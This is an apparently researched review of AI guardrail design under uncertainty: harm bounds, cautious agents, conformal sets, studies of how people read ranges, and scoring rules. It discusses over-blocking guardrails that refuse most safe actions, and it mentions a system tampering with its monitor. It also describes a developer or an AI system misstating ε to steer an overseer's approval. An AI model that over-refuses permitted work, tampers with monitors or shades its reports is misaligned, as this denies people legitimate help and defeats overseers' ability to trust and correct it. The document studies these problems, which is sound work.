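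A theory here can include an interpretation of what people consider harmful, so uncertainty about human values becomes uncertainty about which theory is true. The developer doesn't have to write down a safety rule, but the system needs data that are informative about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work.

### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

The proof follows the number 1 / P(truth | data), the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Each new observation z multiplies this number by

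(probability of z averaged over all theories) / (probability of z under the true theory)

where the average uses the current posterior. To find the expected size of this factor, multiply it by the true probability of each z and add up the results. The true probabilities cancel, and what remains is a sum of averaged predictions, which can't exceed 1. The inverse posterior therefore never grows on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

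A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. By the same reasoning, the true theory's posterior has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(truth | data) ≥ δ · P(truth)

at every moment, however long the system runs. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result still holds when the system's own actions affect what it sees next.

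No better guarantee is possible in general. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only 5%, a false theory gives it 100%, and both predict fair coin tosses from then on. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1%, the first observation reduces it to about 0.05%, and later observations can't raise it because both theories predict them equally well.

The bound on harm takes two more steps. Dividing by the smallest value that the true theory's posterior can take gives

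P(harm | truth) ≤ P(truth | data) · P(harm | truth) / (δ · P(truth))

Nobody can compute the right-hand side, because nobody knows which theory is true. But the truth is one of the theories on the list, so the largest value over the whole list is at least as high:

P(harm | truth) ≤ max over i of P(i | data) · P(harm | i) / (δ · P(truth))

### A multiplier of 2,000

With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01 on the truth, the multiplier 1 / (δ · P(truth)) is 2,000. Suppose an assistant wants to delete old files, and one theory with a posterior of 0.0001 gives harm a probability of 1. If no other theory has a larger product of posterior and harm probability, the bound on the probability of harm is 0.2. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the deletion because of a theory that is almost certainly false.

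The bound is very sensitive to the prior on the truth:

| Prior on the truth | Multiplier | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 0 | infinite | none |

A bound of 2 is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With thousands of theories on the list, most must have priors well below 0.001.

More data can reduce the posteriors of false theories, but the multiplier stays the same. If the system is practically certain of the true theory and the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, the bound is still 0.2. With a threshold of 10%, this guardrail blocks every action whose true probability of harm is above 1 in 20,000, however much data the system has.

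Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend a second bound. They rank the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ · P(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in this set at all times. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set predicts.

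In the example, α has to be just below 0.0005. The theory with a posterior of 0.0001 is then left out of the set if the theories above it hold almost all the remaining posterior probability, so it no longer blocks the deletion. But a theory with a posterior of 0.001 stays in the set, and if it predicts certain harm, the bound is 1. This version of the bound can't exceed 1, but it has the same weakness. A smaller prior on the true theory requires a smaller α, which lets more theories into the set, and eventually at least one of them will predict harm for almost any action.

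The set also keeps theories that the data can't separate. One theory might define harm as what actually happens to people, and another as what the monitoring system records. While the monitoring works, both predict the same data, as candour and its imitation did in the chatbot example. If α is small enough, both very probably stay in the set until the monitoring first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. A system that kept only its most probable theory might have already dropped the first theory.

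### What contamination changes

Every prior in Berger and Berliner's contamination class gives the truth at least 1 − ε times the probability that the reference prior gives it. With ε = 0.1 and a reference probability of 0.01, this minimum is 0.009, and the multiplier rises from 2,000 to about 2,200. If the reference prior gives the truth zero, the minimum is zero, because the adversary can put the contamination q on other theories. Admitting more priors therefore doesn't restore the bound in that case.

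A lower limit on q keeps the multiplier finite. If the list has 1,000 theories and q must give each of them 0.001, the true theory has a prior of at least 0.0001 and the multiplier is at most 200,000. That is too large to be much use, and a theory missing from the list still gets a prior of zero.

An adversary could also use the free tenth to make the harmful theory look more probable. If that theory had a reference prior of 0.01 and a posterior of 0.0001, the extra tenth would raise its posterior to about 0.0012 and the bound from 0.2 to about 2.7. The designer doesn't have to guard against this, because the proof works for any prior chosen before the data arrive, whether or not anyone believes it, as long as it gives the true theory enough probability. The designer can mix the reference prior with a uniform prior over the list and compute one bound from that mixture.

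### Guardrails for an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The agent sees the features and has to learn the hidden list from noisy rewards. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the average reward expected from the best arm. This imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety, because the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

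The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. The first used the ranked set of theories. The second used a simpler bound that assumes independent data, although the experiment's data were not independent. The third used the ordinary posterior average, and the fourth used the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail would not know.

The performance of the guardrail with the ranked set depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. The simpler bound was about as conservative as the ranked set with a low α.

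This result is disappointing for the cautious bounds because their guarantee holds only when α is so small that the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The 1,024 possible hidden lists are all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee at δ = 0.05 needs an α below 0.00005, and any α above about 0.001 carries no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues don't report what share of the safe actions each guardrail blocked, and they list limiting overcaution as an open problem.

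The threshold also has to account for repeated actions. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, because 25 pulls at 10% each lead to at least one explosion 93% of the time. Keeping the total risk over 25 pulls below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per pull.

The experiment favored the posterior average because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the agent's average as accurate as the data allowed. The experiment didn't test a wrong prior, which is when the case for a cautious bound is strongest.

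### Infra-Bayesian agents and a wrong prior

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* includes a test with a wrong prior. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of beliefs and follows the maximin rule. Each belief has a probability distribution, a weight and a constant. A plan's value under a belief is the weight times the expected reward, plus the constant.

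The constant keeps the agent consistent over time. Ordinary updating discards the outcomes that an observation rules out, but the infra-Bayesian agent adds the value each belief expected from those outcomes to that belief's constant. Its choices after the observation therefore agree with the plan that looked best beforehand. Lim's policy example showed that ordinary updating of a set of beliefs doesn't ensure this. If the set contains only one belief, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

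The main test uses two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the arm with the higher chance of reward also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm has the higher chance of reward but none over whether the world is safe, and it plans for the worse of the two possibilities.

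The researchers compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, and a Thompson-sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls below that of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior on a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
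|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without needing a good prior, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior does equally well. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy agent. The regret figures imply that each run has 100 pulls and that the trap causes a loss of 1,000 on about 1% of pulls. In a safe world, the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull than the better arm, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It therefore gathered almost no evidence that could have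 shown the better arm to be safe.

The protection works with much less than total doubt about the kind of world. The higher-reward arm earns an extra 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so an agent that knows which arm is which should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A greedy agent with a 1% prior on a risky world would start out just as cautious if its designer contaminated the prior with an ε of a little over 3% and had it follow the maximin rule. It would also start out making the same mistake in safe worlds.

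The paper's other comparison under this kind of doubt is less persuasive. Its Bayesian agents put all their probability on one extreme case, and the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. So far, the method handles only small problems in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of pulls.

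A set of beliefs can also come from the data, without a prior. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, keep every probability that makes the data at least a fixed fraction as likely as the best fit does. If ten cars have crossed a stretch of road safely and the fraction is 5%, the set includes crash probabilities of up to 26%. After 100 safe crossings the limit is 3%.

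In Löhr and colleagues' simulated driving task, a short route through three hazardous cells has a better average reward than a long detour, but it crashes on about 27% of drives. An agent that used the best-fitting crash probabilities and planned for the worst tail of outcomes still took the short route when its records contained no crashes, because it estimated the danger as zero. When the agent applied the same planning rule to the set of probabilities instead of the best fit, it never crashed. The researchers had decided in advance that avoiding crashes was worth a lower average reward. An overseer who wanted only the best average reward would have preferred the short route.

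### When cautious learning is feasible

Computing a worst case can be much harder than computing an average. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating their ranked set of theories is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) examines how hard it is to learn with sets of beliefs in general.

In their game, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis gives a credal set of possible outcome distributions for each action, and an adversary can pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The learner has to find the action with the highest guaranteed reward. A hypothesis only has to describe part of the world correctly, which is a weaker requirement than the one behind the harm bound, so the learner can succeed without a complete true theory on its list.

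Kosoy and Pathak found a case that a computer can handle efficiently. The possible actions form a ball, the possible outcomes form another ball, and linear equations connect each action to its possible average outcomes. Their algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and its regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so 100 times as many rounds produce only about 10 times as much regret. No algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. (The two researchers had proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.)

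Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all the probability distributions over a finite list), if the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces, as they might under several budget limits), or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best guaranteed action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. The problem remains manageable for a short list of separate actions, which is encouraging for a guardrail that only has to approve or block a proposal.

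An agent can have low regret in this game and still raise many false alarms. Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, whereas the trap experiment measured it against full knowledge of the world. If the true hypothesis allows for a trap, an agent that always takes the worse arm has no regret by their standard, even if the trap never existed.

### The price of a false alarm

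The value of a cautious guardrail depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage they do. In the off-switch example, an action is worth +1 if harmless and −10 if harmful. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a guardrail that blocks all of them does more good than harm as long as it also blocks fewer than about 10% of the safe ones. If 0.1% are harmful, that limit falls to about 1%. But if a harmful action is worth −1,000, as in the trap experiment, blocking everything is about as good as having no guardrail even when only 0.1% of actions are harmful.

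A guardrail that rejects almost everything may therefore be reasonable for actions that could cause an irreversible disaster, but it would be a poor choice for ordinary requests, and people would probably switch it off.

This arithmetic assumes that blocking an action is harmless. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with saying nothing. They say that a different analysis is needed where silence carries its own risk, such as when a medical assistant withholds a warning. Refusing to act can also fail to prevent harm that is already under way, as when a car is sliding towards a wall. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) says that a guardrail can guarantee safety only while some sequence of safe actions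 still exists.

The 2026 design also uses an ordinary posterior instead of the highest estimate among plausible theories. This should produce fewer false alarms, but it brings back the problem of the prior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems don't show whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

Better engineering can't always remove the trade-off. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail for a language model can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't establish how often such mistakes would occur in practice, and a guardrail could still work very well on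 the outputs people ask for.

Designers can make each false alarm less disruptive, though. In *OSGuard* (2026), when a guardrail blocks an action by an AI agent that operates a computer, it returns a brief explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. A false alarm may then require only a second attempt. If the assistant can't delete the old files, for example, it might offer to move them to an archive.

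Another option is for the agent to hand control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised Bayesian agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for a very large loss. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it expects that an unfamiliar plan could add little to them but could bring the large loss. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls below a fixed threshold. The agent also lets mentors act at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from them.

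Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that it won't be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event, so if the mentors have never caused a particular simple disaster, the agent's own planning won't either. The true environment still needs a positive prior, but a small prior loosens their limit on lost performance less than it loosens the harm bound, because the limit grows with the logarithm of 1 / P(truth). Reducing the prior from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million multiplies the terms that depend on it by 3, but increases the multiplier in the harm bound by a factor of 10,000. The mentor must know a safe action whenever the agent hands over control, but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

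## Experiments with people who receive ranges instead of single answers

A guardrail compares its bound with a threshold and acts on the result, but a human overseer who gets the same bound may misread it, distrust it, or replace it with a guess. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to ranges for labels, official statistics and forecasts, not for inferred preferences. An overseer can't learn from experience how far to trust a range of inferred preferences, because nobody can look up what a person really wants, whereas labels and forecasts can usually be checked eventually. The findings most likely to carry over are about how people read a displayed range, such as whether they notice its width.

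Some experiments gave people a best estimate with a range around it, some gave only a range, and a few gave only one end of the range.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction turns a model's guesses into a set of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. The designer first runs the model on examples with known answers and records the probability it gave to each correct answer. If that probability was at least 0.2 in 90% of the examples, the set for a new example contains every answer to which the model gives at least 0.2, with a small correction for the limited number of examples. An easy picture may get a set with one answer, and a hard picture three or four. The stated rate holds as long as the new examples resemble the old ones.

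In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such sets help people. In their main trial, 450 people recruited online each did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 always saw the model's three likeliest answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants that rate.

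| Task | Model's first answer correct | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are differences in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations between participants, and all six are statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the names task, and in the emotion task the group without help was fastest on average.

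The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of the benefit came from learning that the model's confidence was high. When Cresswell and colleagues made the emotion sets slightly larger, averaging 2.8 answers, fewer sets had a single answer and accuracy fell to 56.9%. This is discouraging for overseers, who most need help when the range is wide. The participants also couldn't decline to answer or ask for more evidence, which is what a wide range should prompt an overseer to do.

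People with conformal sets did better on average, but they tended to do worse than people without help on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, which the model was poor at recognising. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but they warn that a model's biases against certain groups could pass to the people using it in the same way. A reward model that fits one group of raters badly could mislead an overseer about that group even while improving the overseer's decisions on average.

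Participants relied on the conformal sets about as much as they should have. In the emotion task, they chose an answer from the set 92% of the time, the same rate at which the sets were meant to contain the right answer. But they had practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every response, and an overseer of inferred preferences gets no such training.

### Sets that lead to better answers

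When people must choose from a set of answers, the most informative set may not be the most useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. If the first answer is correct, the person guesses at random. If the second or third is correct, the person mistakes it for the first 40% of the time, but never confuses the second and third with each other. Shown all three answers, the person is right 49% of the time. Shown only the second and third, the person is right 60% of the time, because they always choose correctly when either of those is the answer.

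The best set therefore leaves out the most probable answer. A conformal set can't do this because it normally adds answers in order of probability. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and so is finding one that is guaranteed to be close. De Toni and colleagues offer a faster method that always does at least as well as the usual conformal sets, according to its own estimate of the person's accuracy. That estimate requires information about which answers the person tends to confuse.

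This set would be a very misleading summary of the evidence, because an overseer would conclude from it that the most likely answer had been ruled out. Lazzati and Metelli's robust reward function had the same problem, since it led to a good choice but contradicted the feedback.

De Toni and colleagues also report an earlier experiment by Straitouri and a co-author, in which people did worse when they could choose answers outside the set. They rejected a set that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside a set that lacked it. This doesn't imply that overseers should also have to stay within the range they receive, because the designer of a conformal set has checked its error rate against known answers, and a range over priors has no such check.

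### A promise about the average

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the guarantee of a conformal set may not match what a decision maker needs. A 90% coverage rate describes the long run over all cases, not the case at hand, and coverage may be much higher than 90% for some kinds of case and much lower for others.

Rare cases are especially likely to be left out. If a plant species appears in 1% of photos, a method can omit it every time and still meet a 90% target. Rare species are often the threatened ones that botanists most want to find. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, therefore divide the model's probability for each answer by how common that answer is, and keep the answers with the highest ratios. The designer can also multiply the ratio by a weight for answers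 that are more important to catch.

The same ratio is informative for the three hypotheses about the chatbot's rater, if the reference prior is taken as a measure of how common each one is. After twenty comparisons, candour has risen from 89% to 98.8% and its imitation from 1% to 1.1%, so both have a ratio of 1.11. Flattery has a ratio of 0.004. Any cutoff between those values keeps candour and imitation and drops flattery, which matches what the feedback established. A 95% set built from the posterior alone would contain only candour. The ratio doesn't show that candour was far more probable at the start, so an overseer would still need the probabilities.

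A set also doesn't show which of its members is more likely. In an example adapted from Hullman and colleagues, a patient's prior probabilities are 1/2 for a harmless rash, 1/3 for psoriasis and 1/6 for melanoma, and a 95% set contains only the last two. A doctor who keeps the original proportions within the set gives melanoma a probability of 32%, while one who treats the two as equally likely gives it 50%. If missing a melanoma is twice as bad as referring a healthy patient, the second doctor refers the patient and the first doesn't. A doctor who plans for the worst member of the set also refers the patient.

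Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that someone who knows only a set's coverage rate gets the strongest guarantee by planning for the set's worst member. A set therefore suits an overseer who follows the maximin rule, but an overseer who wants the best average result needs probabilities.

Probabilities are also easier to combine with what an overseer already knows. Hullman and colleagues point out that experts often have information the model lacks, which makes the model's probability wrong from the expert's point of view. With a range over priors, the overseer can correct both ends. Suppose the probability that a rater wants accuracy ranges from 17% to 95%, and the overseer knows something about the rater that is three times as likely if the rater wants accuracy. If that information is independent of the rater's choices given what the rater wants, it triples the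 odds at each end, and the range becomes 38% to 98%. People seem unlikely to do this calculation in their heads, but software could do it for them.

### Ranges, hedges and trust

Designers may worry that overseers will stop trusting a system that admits uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with official statistics, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, some people read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others read the same estimate with a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read it with a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

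Across the four online experiments, adding a range to the best estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and adding the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the sentence reduced it by 0.21. In an experiment about migration, attitudes to immigration affected how much people trusted the figure but didn't detectably change how they reacted to the range. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it about as much.

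Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range had no detectable effect on trust in either the number of current deaths or a forecast for the next week.

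Results differ between studies. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study, in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of deaths as a range instead of a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges for environmental health risks as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An overseer who has reason to think that a developer wants approval might well interpret a range as the second group did.

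Trust is also the wrong thing to maximise. If a posterior of 95% depends on a doubtful prior, an overseer should trust it less after seeing the range. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, arguing that readers who had never considered that a statistic might be uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they learn that it is. If a range leaves trust unchanged, readers may not have taken it in.

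There is some evidence that people pay little attention to the width of a range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave people ranges half or twice the original width, and matching verbal hedges. This made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In the UK study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw none. Overlooking the width would be a serious failing in an overseer, because the width shows how much the answer depends on the prior. But few readers know whether 140,000 is a lot in unemployment statistics. A probability that could be anything from 17% to 95% is more obviously uncertain, so overseers may do better.

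An honest report of a range over priors would also have to warn about errors in the rater model. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes a survey experiment that suggests what such a warning might do. In it, 1,174 American adults read a prediction about rising sea levels, and half of them also read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. Giving the best and worst cases with the best estimate raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Adding the storm surge warning to the range left the share 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the best estimate. A warning that the rater model may be wrong similarly admits a source of error without giving its size, though lower trust might be justified in that case.

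### Leaving out the best estimate

Most of these ranges came with a best estimate. The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range without one. Some people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and others read only that it had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000. Compared with a single number, the range with a best estimate didn't significantly change trust in the figure, while the range alone lowered it by about half a point.

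A third version, "116,000 (±99,000)", gave the best estimate with exactly the same range and also lowered trust by about half a point, so the missing estimate may not fully explain the drop. In the migration experiment, the ± version had no significant effect. The result for ranges without a best estimate comes from one experiment and would be worth repeating.

People who get no best estimate may invent their own. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, participants estimated how many works in an art collection were genuine. In one case, the range had a lower end of 10 and a midpoint of 14, and the answers clustered at those two numbers and at 12, halfway between them.

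These habits would affect how an overseer judges the chatbot. After twenty comparisons, the probability that the rater wants candour ranges from 88.0% to 99.0% at ε = 0.1. An overseer who requires 90% would approve the candid style if they took the midpoint, 93.5%, but would refuse it if they took the lower end. For the imitation of candour, the range is 1.0% to 12.0%, and the midpoint, 6.5%, is about six times the reference posterior of 1.1%.

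Some readers may take the worse end of a range as the answer. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* reviews studies in which ranges made a risk seem greater than a single estimate did, and in which people saw the upper limit as the most reliable figure. Such readers would treat the probability of imitation as 12%, even if the designer meant the range to show how little was known.

Adding a best estimate would discourage these guesses, but for inferred preferences the usual candidate is the posterior from the reference prior, and the range was meant to show how uncertain that number is. The best estimate in the unemployment figures came from a survey, whereas this one would come partly from a prior that nobody could check. An overseer who saw 98.8% beside the range might still trust it as much as a survey estimate.

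The ends of a range can also seem firmer than they are. In experiments in *The boundary effect*, people counted outcomes inside a range as correctly predicted and outcomes outside it as errors, even when the researchers had drawn the limits arbitrarily. The upper limit of 12% for imitation comes from setting ε at 0.1, and would be about 23% with ε at 0.2. If the designer doesn't explain this, an overseer may think the feedback has ruled out 15%. People may also remember the range as narrower than it was. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people judged the range of experts' climate projections. Their typical answer was about right when the projections were imprecise, but about a third too narrow when the projections also conflicted with each other.

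### A worst case by itself

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) reports a sea-level experiment in which every participant saw a best estimate and one group also saw the worst case. Showing the full range improved people's reactions compared with the best estimate alone, but adding only the worst case did not. This is a reason to include the better end of a range, at least if the aim is to be believed. Because no group saw the worst case alone, the experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to it, although it is often the first study that comes to mind in support of showing only a worst case.

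*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that researchers have rarely studied estimates with a single bound. It explains that people are likely to interpret "at least 1.5 degrees" as close to 1.5, even though the phrase literally allows any larger number, because they assume that a speaker who expected 4 degrees would have given a higher bound. By the same reasoning, an overseer who reads that the probability of accuracy is "at least 17%" will probably think it is not much higher, although the reference posterior from even odds is 95%.

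The wording also affects which outcome people think about. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Hohle and Teigen on climate forecasts. A "more than x%" chance drew people's attention to the event happening, and a "less than x%" chance drew it to the event not happening. A worst-case report about harm is an upper bound, so its natural wording is "less than a 20% chance of harm". That wording could reassure an overseer when the designer meant the report as a warning.

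People also interpret a worst case differently when they see a best case next to it. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a given scenario came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite scenario, although it described a different possible future and logically should have made no difference. How bad an overseer thinks the worst case is may therefore depend on whether the report also includes the best case.

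These studies measured attention, trust and forecasts. None had people approve or block an AI system's action after seeing only a worst case, and none showed people a range that widened as evidence arrived, as happens in dilation. We have good evidence on how a full range with a best estimate affects trust, but little on whether it improves decisions. Cresswell and colleagues did measure decisions, but they gave people sets of labels without probabilities.

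Researchers could fill this gap by setting the true rewards themselves, as Cui and colleagues did in the taxi experiment. For example, they could pay raters to pursue a hidden objective, give the inference a bad prior in some rounds, and show overseers a single posterior, a worst case, a range, or a range with a best estimate. The overseers could approve, refuse, or pay for more feedback, and the researchers could score the results against the hidden objective. If results under two displays differed by about 0.35 standard deviations, as trust did between a single number and a range alone, the experiment would need about 130 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

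## Whether to report the range, and whether the report can be made truthful

The sender of a range may want the overseer to make a particular decision. After twenty comparisons, the chatbot's candid style misses approval at ε = 0.1, because the lower posterior of candour is 88.0% and the overseer requires 90%. A developer who wants approval can state an ε of 0.08 instead, which raises the lower posterior to 90.1%. A system whose training punished mistakes but not delays would do better if the overseer withheld approval, and it can state an ε of 0.2, which lowers the lower posterior to 77%. Checking the arithmetic would not expose either choice, because the arithmetic is correct in all three cases. Both choices are dishonest because ε should describe how much the sender doubts the reference prior, and here the sender picks it to influence the decision.

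### Paying for an honest probability

Scoring rules are the standard way to elicit a truthful report of a single probability. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting something other than their real belief, and strictly proper if any other report would lower it.

Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 60% chance, and the rule pays the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Reporting 60% earns 0.52 on average, but reporting 100% earns 0.60, so it pays to exaggerate. The quadratic rule pays

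1 − (o − q)²

where q is the reported chance of rain, and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real belief is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. The forecaster now expects 0.76 from reporting 60%, 0.72 from reporting 80% and 0.60 from reporting 100%.

An honest forecaster's expected payment, 1 − p(1 − p), is a convex curve in their belief p. The expected payment from any fixed report q is a straight line that touches the curve at p = q and lies below it everywhere else, so reporting a belief they don't hold lowers their expected payment. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, with finitely many outcomes, every proper rule comes from a convex curve like this one.

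This assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule can be proper for that forecaster but not for one who dislikes risk. For example, if a forecaster values money in proportion to its square root and believes an event is 60% likely, their best report under the quadratic rule is about 57.5%. Paying the square of the score would make 60% the best report again, but an overseer can make that correction only if they know the forecaster's attitude to risk.

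### When the belief is a range

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) ask whether a scoring rule can work for a forecaster who holds a set of probabilities. They call a rule proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the set. They prove that the only proper rules give the same score whatever the forecaster reports.

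The proof compares a forecaster who knows nothing with one who believes that the chance of rain is exactly 60%. The ignorant forecaster's range includes every probability from 0 to 100%, so reporting that whole range must earn at least as much on average as reporting 60%, even if the true chance is 60%. But the forecaster who believes 60% must earn at least as much on average by reporting 60% as by reporting the whole range. Both reports must therefore earn the same on average if the chance is 60%. Repeating the argument for every probability and every range shows that the payment cannot depend on the report.

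A forecaster whose probability is a range often can't rank two reports, because one may earn more if the chance of rain is 40% and the other if it is 60%. Earlier theorems had similar conclusions, and Singh and colleagues note that rules that compromise can end up rewarding false precision.

### Announcing how the overseer will decide

In their solution, the decision maker who will use the forecast tells the forecaster in advance how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging or by the maximin rule. The decision maker then pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision earns. The forecaster uses the announced rule to settle their own indecision, so an honest report leads to the decision the forecaster also considers best.

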